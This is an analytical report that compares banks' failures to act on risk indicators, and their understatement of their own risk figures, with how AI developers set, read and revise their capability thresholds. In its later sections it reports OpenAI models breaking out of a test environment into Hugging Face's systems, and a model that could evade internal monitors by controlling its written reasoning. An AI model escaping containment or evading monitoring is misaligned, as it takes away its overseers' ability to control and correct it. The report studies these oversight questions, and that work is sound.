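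These forms can follow one another, each making the next look smaller. With Archegos, the bank first got used to the breaches and then changed the scenario. That change was meant to be temporary but became, in effect, a standing exception.

### What cases chosen for failure can show

The four cases show that an indicator can turn red well before a disaster and that a bank can fail to act on it. They cannot show how often this happens, because the reports were commissioned only after the banks had lost money or broken the law. Case reports therefore cover only the incident column of the two-by-two table for grading warnings. This section also includes only cases in which the indicators had signalled, so it contains no misses and cannot be used to estimate a hit rate.

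The investigators also knew the outcome of each case. In April 2007, Société Générale's staff found a gap of €95 million between the desk's figures and the accounts. The gap looks damning to a reader who knows that fake trades caused it, but at the time it was one of many discrepancies in an understaffed department where the volume of trades had doubled in a year. To judge the decision of the person who found it, we would need to know how many similar gaps had innocent explanations.

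Société Générale has published rare evidence on this point. After discovering Kerviel's fraud, its inspectors searched the bank's trading businesses around the world for similar frauds. They looked for the techniques he had used and for warning signs such as too little holiday, abnormal growth in profits and letters from stock exchanges. They interviewed 315 people whose profiles needed a closer look, along with their managers, checked their trades, and found that none of the 315 had used Kerviel's methods.

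The inspectors found no frauds among 315 people, so the precision of this screening was probably below 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Its precision for all misconduct could be higher, because the inspectors were looking for only one type of fraud. Still, a manager who received such a flag about a trader in 2007 would have been right to think it was most likely a false alarm.

The manager would still have been wrong to ignore it. If we generously add Kerviel to the group and treat the chance of a fraud as 1 in 316, a check that reliably prevented a €4.9 billion loss would be worth up to about €15 million per person. An interview and a few calls to counterparties cost far less. Even if the true chance were a hundred times lower, the check would be worth up to about €150,000 per person. The mistake was to close the alerts without a cheap, independent check, which the staff could have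 made without believing that Kerviel was a criminal.

### Two warnings that reached someone who acted

An indicator finally exposed Kerviel. At the end of 2007 he was hiding his €1.5 billion profit behind eight fake trades, recorded as deals with another company in the group. The daily report on counterparty risk did not include trades within the group. In the first days of January he changed the counterparty to an outside firm, and on 7 January the risk department's system showed a very high exposure to that firm.

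The risk department passed the alert to a support team, where a member of staff asked Kerviel to explain. She later admitted that she had not understood his answer. On 9 January Kerviel cancelled the trades, and the exposure disappeared from the report. The risk department closed the alert the next day.

The accounting department, however, had received a copy of the data on 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled the trades, and used it to calculate how much capital the bank needed. On 15 January the result came out far higher than expected, and the staff traced the excess to the same eight trades. Colleagues told them the problem had gone away, but they still had to explain the year-end figure. Kerviel gave them several explanations and changed his story about who the counterparty was. They kept asking, called a meeting with him on 17 January and took the matter to the trading division the next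 day. On Saturday 19 January someone contacted the supposed counterparty, and the bank discovered that the trades were fake.

The second check succeeded for two reasons, and a bank could reproduce both conditions. The accountants worked from a fixed copy of the data, which Kerviel could not alter. They also needed an explanation they understood, whereas the support team had only needed the exposure to disappear. But the check came too late to prevent the loss. Kerviel started January with no index bets and had built up €49 billion of them by the 18th. If he added to them evenly, he held about €19 billion when the support team first questioned him on 8 January. Making the same phone call that day might have prevented more than half of the losing position.

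Goldman Sachs is a better example of a loss avoided. In December 2006 its mortgage desk lost money on ten trading days in a row. The amounts were not alarming, but the pattern was unusual, and the finance chief, David Viniar, called a meeting of traders and risk managers. They reviewed the desk's positions and decided to reduce the bank's exposure to mortgages. Joe Nocera told the story in the *New York Times Magazine* in January 2009. Goldman avoided most of the mortgage losses that crippled several of its rivals in 2007 and 2008.

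The indicator here was a run of small losses, which fits Curti and Migueis's finding that frequent past losses predict future ones well. No preset threshold required the meeting. Viniar's group acted because the daily results went to people senior enough to order a sale who did not depend on the desk's own valuation of its holdings.

The example has weaknesses as evidence. Goldman's executives supplied much of the account after events had proved them right, and other banks may have cut their exposure after similar runs of losses and gained nothing. Goldman also benefited more than everyone else did. In 2011, Senate investigators criticised it for selling mortgage securities to clients while betting against the same market, so some of the losses it avoided fell on its customers.

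## Comparative studies: banks that understate their own risk measures

Investigators usually find a distorted risk figure only after a disaster. Economists have looked for such distortions across many banks by comparing each bank's own risk figure with later outcomes or with other banks' figures. Their studies cover market risk (losses when prices move) and credit risk (losses when borrowers fail to repay), where estimates can be checked against results. For example, a bank that estimates tomorrow's trading loss can compare it with the actual loss a day later. No comparable study of operational KRIs, such as cancelled trades, appears to exist, so applying these results to KRIs is an inference.

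### Trading losses larger than the banks predicted

Under the capital rules that these studies examined, a large bank's capital requirement for market risk depended on its own estimate of its value at risk (VaR), the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators call a day when the loss exceeds VaR an exception. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that estimates its VaR accurately should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. If the bank takes more risk, its VaR should rise and its average number of exceptions should stay the same.

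Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used this property to look for understatement. They collected 497 quarterly observations on 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter over the whole period, close to what accurate figures would produce, but the average rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009.

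A low VaR reduces the capital a bank must hold, so a bank that is short of equity (shareholders' money) has the most to gain from one. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. They estimate that a bank with one standard deviation less equity understated its VaR by about 20%.

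The researchers tested several innocent explanations. Because some banks may have worse models, they compared each bank with its own average. Because turbulent markets may have surprised all banks at once, they also compared banks within the same quarter. To allow for outdated models, they dropped 2007 from the data in one test and controlled for each bank's recent exceptions in another. The link with equity remained in every test.

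It is harder to rule out that a bank's model got worse just as its equity fell. To test this, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in a green zone and faces no penalty. A bank with five to nine is in a yellow zone and faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank in the green zone therefore has more reason to be cautious than one already heading for yellow. Banks with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and those with four to eight averaged 2.38. When they moved the threshold to other values as a check, Begley and colleagues found no meaningful effect.

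This last test provides limited evidence because only 24 observations fall in the yellow group, and a run of exceptions may just mean that the bank has a poor model. The main result also depends on the financial crisis. Without the quarters from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the link between equity and exceptions is indistinguishable from zero in the strictest version of the analysis. The study is good evidence that weak banks understated their risk in one crisis, but not that banks do so all the time.

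Banks could have understated their risk measures without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk differs systematically with the simulation method a bank chooses, the holding period and the amount of historical data. Banks with low equity tended to choose less conservative methods. JPMorgan's change of model in 2012 was an unusually abrupt example of how much such a choice can change reported risk.

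### Default estimates that set a bank's own capital

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) makes a better comparison, between two banks' estimates of the same quantity when the estimate affected only one bank's capital requirement. From 2007, German banks could apply to set their capital for loans using their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default within a year. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 applied, and supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time. During the changeover, each of these banks therefore had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others whose requirement did not.

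The table shows averages for those 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Estimate set the capital requirement | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that actually defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates were too low when they were used to set the capital requirement and slightly too high otherwise. Behn and colleagues then compared different banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, which should match because they describe the firm rather than the loan. The estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than the others.

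This comparison rules out the explanation that the banks had merely moved their riskier borrowers first. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for each bank in each year, so differences between banks do not explain it. The recession does not explain it either, since the gap lasted through the recovery. Poor modelling is also an unlikely cause, because the approved models were slightly better than the others at identifying which firms would default.

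The understatement was greatest where banks had most to gain, such as at banks with little capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimated default rates, the average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Part of this ninefold gap would appear even if every error were honest, because the lowest estimates include many that are too low by chance. The same sorted groups were used for a rough calculation that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion, or 76%, more capital if they had used actual default rates. The comparison within firms does not have this selection problem and is more reliable.

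The understatement came mostly from new loans. Banks did not cut their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, and supervisors would have noticed such cuts. Banks may therefore not have intended to mislead anyone. If several banks compete to lend to a firm, the one whose model is most optimistic about the firm may be the most likely to win the business. The data then include only that bank's estimate and leave out the more cautious ones.

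The interest rates are evidence against this explanation. A bank that thought a borrower was safe should have charged it less, but the loans with the low estimates had higher rates. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the risk, though they do not accuse the banks of fraud. However, the researchers had to infer the rates from firms' accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan observations.

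### Different estimates for the same loan

In the United States, groups of banks often share a large loan, called a syndicated loan, and each bank must estimate the borrower's probability of default. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared the estimates that 15 banks reported to regulators for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013 with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it.

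Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A bank whose core capital ratio was one percentage point lower gave default probability estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower, relative to its peers. That difference is small for one loan, but it is about a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point.

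Plosser and Santos found evidence against three other explanations for why banks with less capital report lower risk estimates. Lack of skill should produce errors in both directions, but these estimates were consistently low. A relaxed attitude to risk should be fairly permanent, but the same bank's estimates fell relative to its peers' when its capital ratio fell. The pattern was also at least as strong among banks that had arranged the loan themselves. Those banks have other reasons to take part, such as fees, so their low estimates are less likely to come from buying into only the loans they consider unusually safe.

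The banks with less capital also produced less informative risk estimates, in that the estimates explained less of the variation in the interest rates the banks charged. Optimism alone does not easily explain this, though the evidence comes from only eight banks.

Unlike the German study, this one does not compare the estimates with actual defaults. If every bank in a syndicate understated the risk by the same amount, the median would fall too and the method would detect nothing.

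The two credit studies also differ on which loans' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest proportional gap for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that the link between understatement and capital, measured in percentage points, was strongest for risky ones. Both findings may be right because they use different units. But both papers explain their results by the fact that, under the capital formula, a given cut in the risk estimate saves more capital on a safe loan. Behn and colleagues argue that banks therefore gain most by understating the risk of safe loans, while Plosser and Santos argue that banks must understate the risk of risky loans by more to save as much. Because the same feature can be used to explain either pattern, it is weak evidence of motive. The comparisons of the same firm, and of the same bank over time, are much stronger evidence.

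### The conditions for gaming

In each study, the risk that banks reported affected their costs. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from the German data, where banks gave lower risk estimates for the same firm when those estimates determined their capital requirements. Banks also change other parts of the capital calculation under pressure. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, finds that when European regulators tested banks' capital in 2011, banks reported substantially more capital by changing their regulatory adjustments, without a matching rise in equity or fall in risk.

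The banks also calculated the figure themselves, and understated it more where outsiders could not easily check it. Plosser and Santos found a weaker link between understatement and a bank's capital when the borrower's shares traded publicly. More information is available about such borrowers. Behn and colleagues found a smaller effect for the few German firms with outside credit ratings.

Finally, banks had the strongest incentive to understate their risk when it was highest, because losses in a crisis use up a bank's equity and investors become reluctant to provide more.

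This can make an indicator fail exactly when people need it. Suppose a bank's true risk is 100 in calm years, it reports 100, and the threshold is 150. In a crisis its true risk rises to 180. If it now understates by 20%, it reports 144 and stays below the threshold. A constant understatement of 20% would do less harm, because a supervisor could discover it and lower the threshold to 120. But nobody can learn from calm years about a distortion that appears only in a crisis. Up to 2006, banks had so few exceptions that their VaR even seemed too cautious.

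KRIs may meet the same conditions, though less uniformly. Few KRIs affect a bank's capital, but a red reading can cost a manager a bonus or lead to an unwelcome review, and the manager's own staff may supply the data. An AI developer is in a similar position if it runs its own capability tests and must delay a release when the score is too high. The pressure to understate the score could be strongest for the most dangerous model, if that is also the model the developer most wants to release. These studies make that a reasonable concern but do not test it.

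### What regulators have tried

**Backtesting penalties** raise a bank's capital requirement if it has too many exceptions. They were in force throughout the period Begley and colleagues studied and did not prevent the understatement, though it might have been worse without them.

The size of the penalty helps explain why banks understate their risk. The basic capital requirement is three times VaR, so a bank whose true VaR is $100 million should hold $300 million. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million. Assuming its gains and losses follow a bell curve, it should then expect about eight exceptions a year instead of two or three. Under the Basel schedule, eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, which brings the requirement back to $300 million. The penalty therefore only restores the capital that an honest bank would have held, and does so months late. Because the multiplier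 stops at 4, a bank that understates its VaR by more than 25% still holds less capital than it should at the maximum penalty, unless its supervisor withdraws permission to use the model.

Begley and colleagues suggest two changes, neither of which has a track record. The first is to make the penalty depend on how short of capital the bank and the banking system were when the bank understated its risk. The second is to compare each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in that quarter, which would help separate understatement from a bad quarter for everyone.

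Floors limit what a bank can gain by understating its risk. The final Basel III standard sets a minimum of 0.05% for the estimated probability of default on company loans. That would have done little in Germany, where the average estimate was 0.06% even for the safest-looking loans. A separate floor on total risk-weighted assets should matter more, because banks' own models can't reduce the total below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. But a bank at that floor also gains nothing from making its model more accurate. It is too early to know how well the floors work.

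Some rules are moving towards greater use of banks' own models. The Risk.net page *Market risk modelling* reports that American regulators have reduced the extra capital that banks need if they use their own market-risk models, and that the trade body Isda estimates the reduction at 59%.

Benchmark portfolios let supervisors compare how different banks rate the same real or hypothetical assets. American regulators expanded their collection of syndicated-loan data in 2009 partly for this purpose, yet Plosser and Santos found the bias in data from the following years. They also warn that formal comparisons could lead banks to report what they expect others to report, which would make the estimates agree more closely without making them more accurate. A bank may also treat a hypothetical portfolio more carefully than its real loans.

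**Closer supervision** has the best evidence of an effect, but also a clear drawback. In Behn and colleagues' study, German supervisors had approved every model that set capital requirements. They may have missed the understated estimates partly because they checked models one at a time. A model that gives each of 1,000 firms the median default probability of 0.38% predicts about four defaults a year. If that estimate is a quarter too low, the number to expect is about five, and it would take many years of data to tell the difference.

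In 2014 a central European supervisor took over the largest banks in the euro area. Haselmann, Singla and Vig found in *Supranational supervision* that these banks then had to hold more capital than banks still under local supervisors for loans to the same firm. The central supervisor also ended the preferential treatment that local supervisors had given larger banks. However, the banks' risk models became less informative, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks.

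Supervisors could go further and produce the risk estimates themselves. Behn and colleagues doubt this would solve the problem, because of Goodhart's law. Banks would learn the supervisor's model and lend more to firms whose risk it underestimated.

The German interest rates suggest an easier check, comparing the figure a bank reports with one it uses to make money. Those rates reflected risk better than the reported estimates did, but supervisors did not see them. A bank that understates a borrower's risk to its supervisor can hold less capital, but it loses money if it uses the same understated estimate to set the interest rate.

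## How AI developers have set, read and moved their capability thresholds

AI developers have more control over their thresholds than banks had over their risk models. A developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can later rewrite the policy. Banks with some of this control understated their risk when a low figure benefited them. But AI developers publish their policies, so anyone can compare the wording before and after a change.

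### The thresholds as written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model opens an unprecedented route to it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in making a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

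OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have crossed the capability threshold. The framework does not list these scores, and passing one does not alone determine the decision, which also reflects "holistic judgment". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

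OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow the same general pattern as OpenAI. All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so their wording is easy to compare. The table uses OpenAI's Critical level, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's 2026 policy. The entry on who decides at Anthropic comes from an earlier version of its policy.

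| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A model that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or AI-driven progress at twice the baseline pace | AI use has made progress substantially faster than in the past; a separate level covers full automation of research teams |
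| Evidence | Automated tests with preset scores, then expert studies | Research tasks, trends in capability, staff surveys | "Early warning" tests with an alert score |
| Margin | None fixed; work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross | Expected progress counts as well as observed progress | The alert should come before a model can reach the threshold between tests |
| Who decides | Leadership, on an internal group's advice | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Internal safety councils |
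| What follows | A halt until the company has specified Critical safeguards | Closer monitoring, security research and risk reports | A response plan, which may include a halt |

OpenAI's threshold is reached when progress is five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's requires only a doubling of the pace. Anthropic's should therefore be reached much earlier, but reaching it commits the company to less.

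Developers used to put numbers on their early-warning margins. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It designed the warning signs to appear about a sixfold increase in effective compute before the danger. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Later versions promise regular tests without that schedule. Google DeepMind's alert has worked as intended at least once. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert score for cyberattacks, but the company judged that the model had not reached the threshold.

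### Few thresholds have numbers

SaferAI, the group that applied the terms KRI and KCI to AI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated a numerical risk tolerance or the capability at which they would pause development. SaferAI wrote the criteria, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with its approach, but anyone can check the frameworks for these omissions.

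The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also found in its July 2025 safety index that developers usually did not explain how particular tests related to the risk. Without that explanation, readers cannot judge from even a precise score how close a model is to being dangerous.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework with numerical thresholds that an outsider could check. It requires models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. But the first threshold measures a safeguard rather than a capability, and a model that lied 49% of the time would pass the second. xAI uses the MASK score as a sign of whether people could lose control of a model, but nobody has shown that the two are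 closely linked.

### Which changes were learning and which were drift

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework a "living document", and every developer reserves the right to revise its policy. A revision counts as learning if the new rule measures the risk more accurately, and as threshold drift if it allows a risk that the old rule did not. The table applies this test to the main changes.

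| Date | Change | Developer's reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between routine tests instead of three | To avoid rushed, poor-quality testing | Mixed: better tests, less warning |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion | It falls outside the definition of severe harm and needs society-wide solutions | Drift |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking nuclear and radiological risks and makes them a research topic | It cannot study them fully without classified information | Drift |
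| April 2025 | OpenAI gives AI self-improvement its own category | The risk is distinct and may be irreversible | Learning |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | The rival would already have raised the risk | Drift, written in advance |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Models could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | Learning |
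| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its promise to pause | Stopping alone would not help if rivals carried on | Drift in the response |
| August 2026 | OpenAI monitors all tool-using reinforcement learning on its strongest models | Risks during development grow with capability | Learning |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion within six months. OpenAI dropped the category from its framework, the first version of which rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's reasons unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion needs a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from measuring it.

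OpenAI has since returned to harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. That document may also define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach. A legal requirement seems to have led OpenAI to cover again at least some of what it had dropped from its voluntary policy.

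The nuclear change shows a side effect of requiring measurable thresholds. OpenAI tracks only the risks it can test for, so it can stop tracking a danger because the danger is hard to measure. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and still trains its models to refuse help with nuclear weapons, but no result from testing a model's nuclear capabilities now triggers a preset response.

To use the clause about rivals, OpenAI must confirm the rival's release, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit each adjustment, but they would not prevent risk from rising gradually if several companies each adjusted in response to the last.

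Anthropic's largest change left the capability thresholds in place but weakened the commitments they trigger. In 2023 it promised to pause if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a hostile commentary, calls this the only commitment in the policy that bound the company. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Time* reported that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

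Anthropic may be right that if one careful company stops, the others will overtake it. But it already knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023. The difference by then was that keeping the promise meant giving up more.

A smaller revision raises suspicion because of its timing. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under that standard. The exclusion may be reasonable, because it is very hard to protect a model from a skilled employee with wide access. JPMorgan also had legitimate reasons to replace its risk model while it was over its risk limit.

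Some changes happened without any edit to a policy, because tests became saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. A low score on an easy test can show that a model is safe, but a passing score removes that evidence without showing that the model is dangerous. Anthropic reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, and it asked its own heavy users how much the model helped. Their median answer was that it doubled their productivity.

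Such answers are unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and recommended a larger staff survey with different framing and more detailed answer options. It also asked for more leading indicators. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

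A developer that can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold can treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic did this for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4. By August 2026 it was also acting as though its models could significantly help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, according to a news report on Webull, a broker's site. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, according to the same report. These readings became stricter as the evidence became less certain, whereas drift would have loosened them.

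Treating a threshold as crossed helps only if the safeguards work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so it had no working key control indicator (KCI) for that safeguard.

### OpenAI's dispute over a High rating

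In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping one of the safeguards the rating required. The safeguard was meant to protect against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, during large-scale use inside the company.

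OpenAI replied that the safeguard applied only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

The framework's wording favors the critics. Its main table describes each risk in one column and lists the safeguards in another. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, in a passage about models that could escape OpenAI's monitoring. The safeguard column requires protection against misalignment at the High level without any such condition. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response whenever a model is High in any category. OpenAI's best counterargument is that the safeguards are "risk-specific", so a safeguard should not apply if its risk is absent.

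Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguard depended on a condition that OpenAI had not defined precisely enough for an outsider to check, because the 2025 revision had made long-range autonomy a research topic without a High or Critical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that revision, had already raised concerns about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, which it noted was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

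### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The next dispute began in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

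Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Nolan that the model appeared to have met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that it had on a plain reading, but thought this could be disputed because the flaws the models used might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core.

That objection affects only the first condition. The second condition does not mention severity, but the framework does not define a "novel" strategy or a "hardened" target. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released and rated High. The other was more capable and unreleased. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, and said that it was conducting a review. The first model that OpenAI later announced as Critical was neither of these.

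That model was Astra, which OpenAI says had no part in the intrusion. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and the views of experts. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all uses of the model as an agent.

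When OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026, it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

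OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later, on 28 August. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model on 3 September.

The designation relied heavily on expert judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In expert-led studies, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. These results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but OpenAI gave no score at which Astra became Critical, so a later model's results cannot be compared with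 a fixed threshold.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on what the promise meant. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had published a Critical standard. Instead, it paused some work, continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls and described its safeguards in a series of posts. On a looser reading, it only had to decide internally what safeguards were sufficient, which it had done by 1 September. OpenAI made the formal designation after it had built the safeguards and restarted the run, so the rule for Critical models never stopped any work that the company had not already chosen to stop.

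The looser reading makes measurements of the safeguards very important. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This refusal rate is a KCI, but OpenAI did not announce the minimum it required. Another KCI got worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI had just expanded its monitoring as one of its safeguards.

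The threshold worked fairly well as a warning before release. OpenAI had 27 days between "cannot rule out" and release, and it used them to slow down and strengthen its safeguards. But the threshold came too late as a warning before development, because a Critical model poses a danger to its developer as soon as it can act, and OpenAI found the ability by testing a model it was already using. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards if the company forecasts that a model will become Critical, which would give more time, but only if the forecast is right.

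OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI described those practices again in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, three months after it released a Critical model.

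It is also uncertain who is doing the work at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing for its public share offering that it had met one of its thresholds for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

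The threshold is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that two years of progress at the baseline pace happen in one. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. It must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

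Whether progress counts as a doubling depends on the baseline. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. The current policy uses both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The company was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025. If that year counts towards the baseline, progress must be faster still to count as a doubling. The change reflects learning, because it focuses the threshold on AI's own contribution, but it also makes the same overall pace less likely to trigger the threshold.

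Estimates approached the threshold during the year. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private report, calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

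The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. After about eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes both a modest speed-up and one well past the threshold.

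People with similar evidence therefore reached different conclusions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.

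The public cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Public activity figures are a poor substitute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If progress has only about doubled, the amount of code greatly overstates the acceleration.

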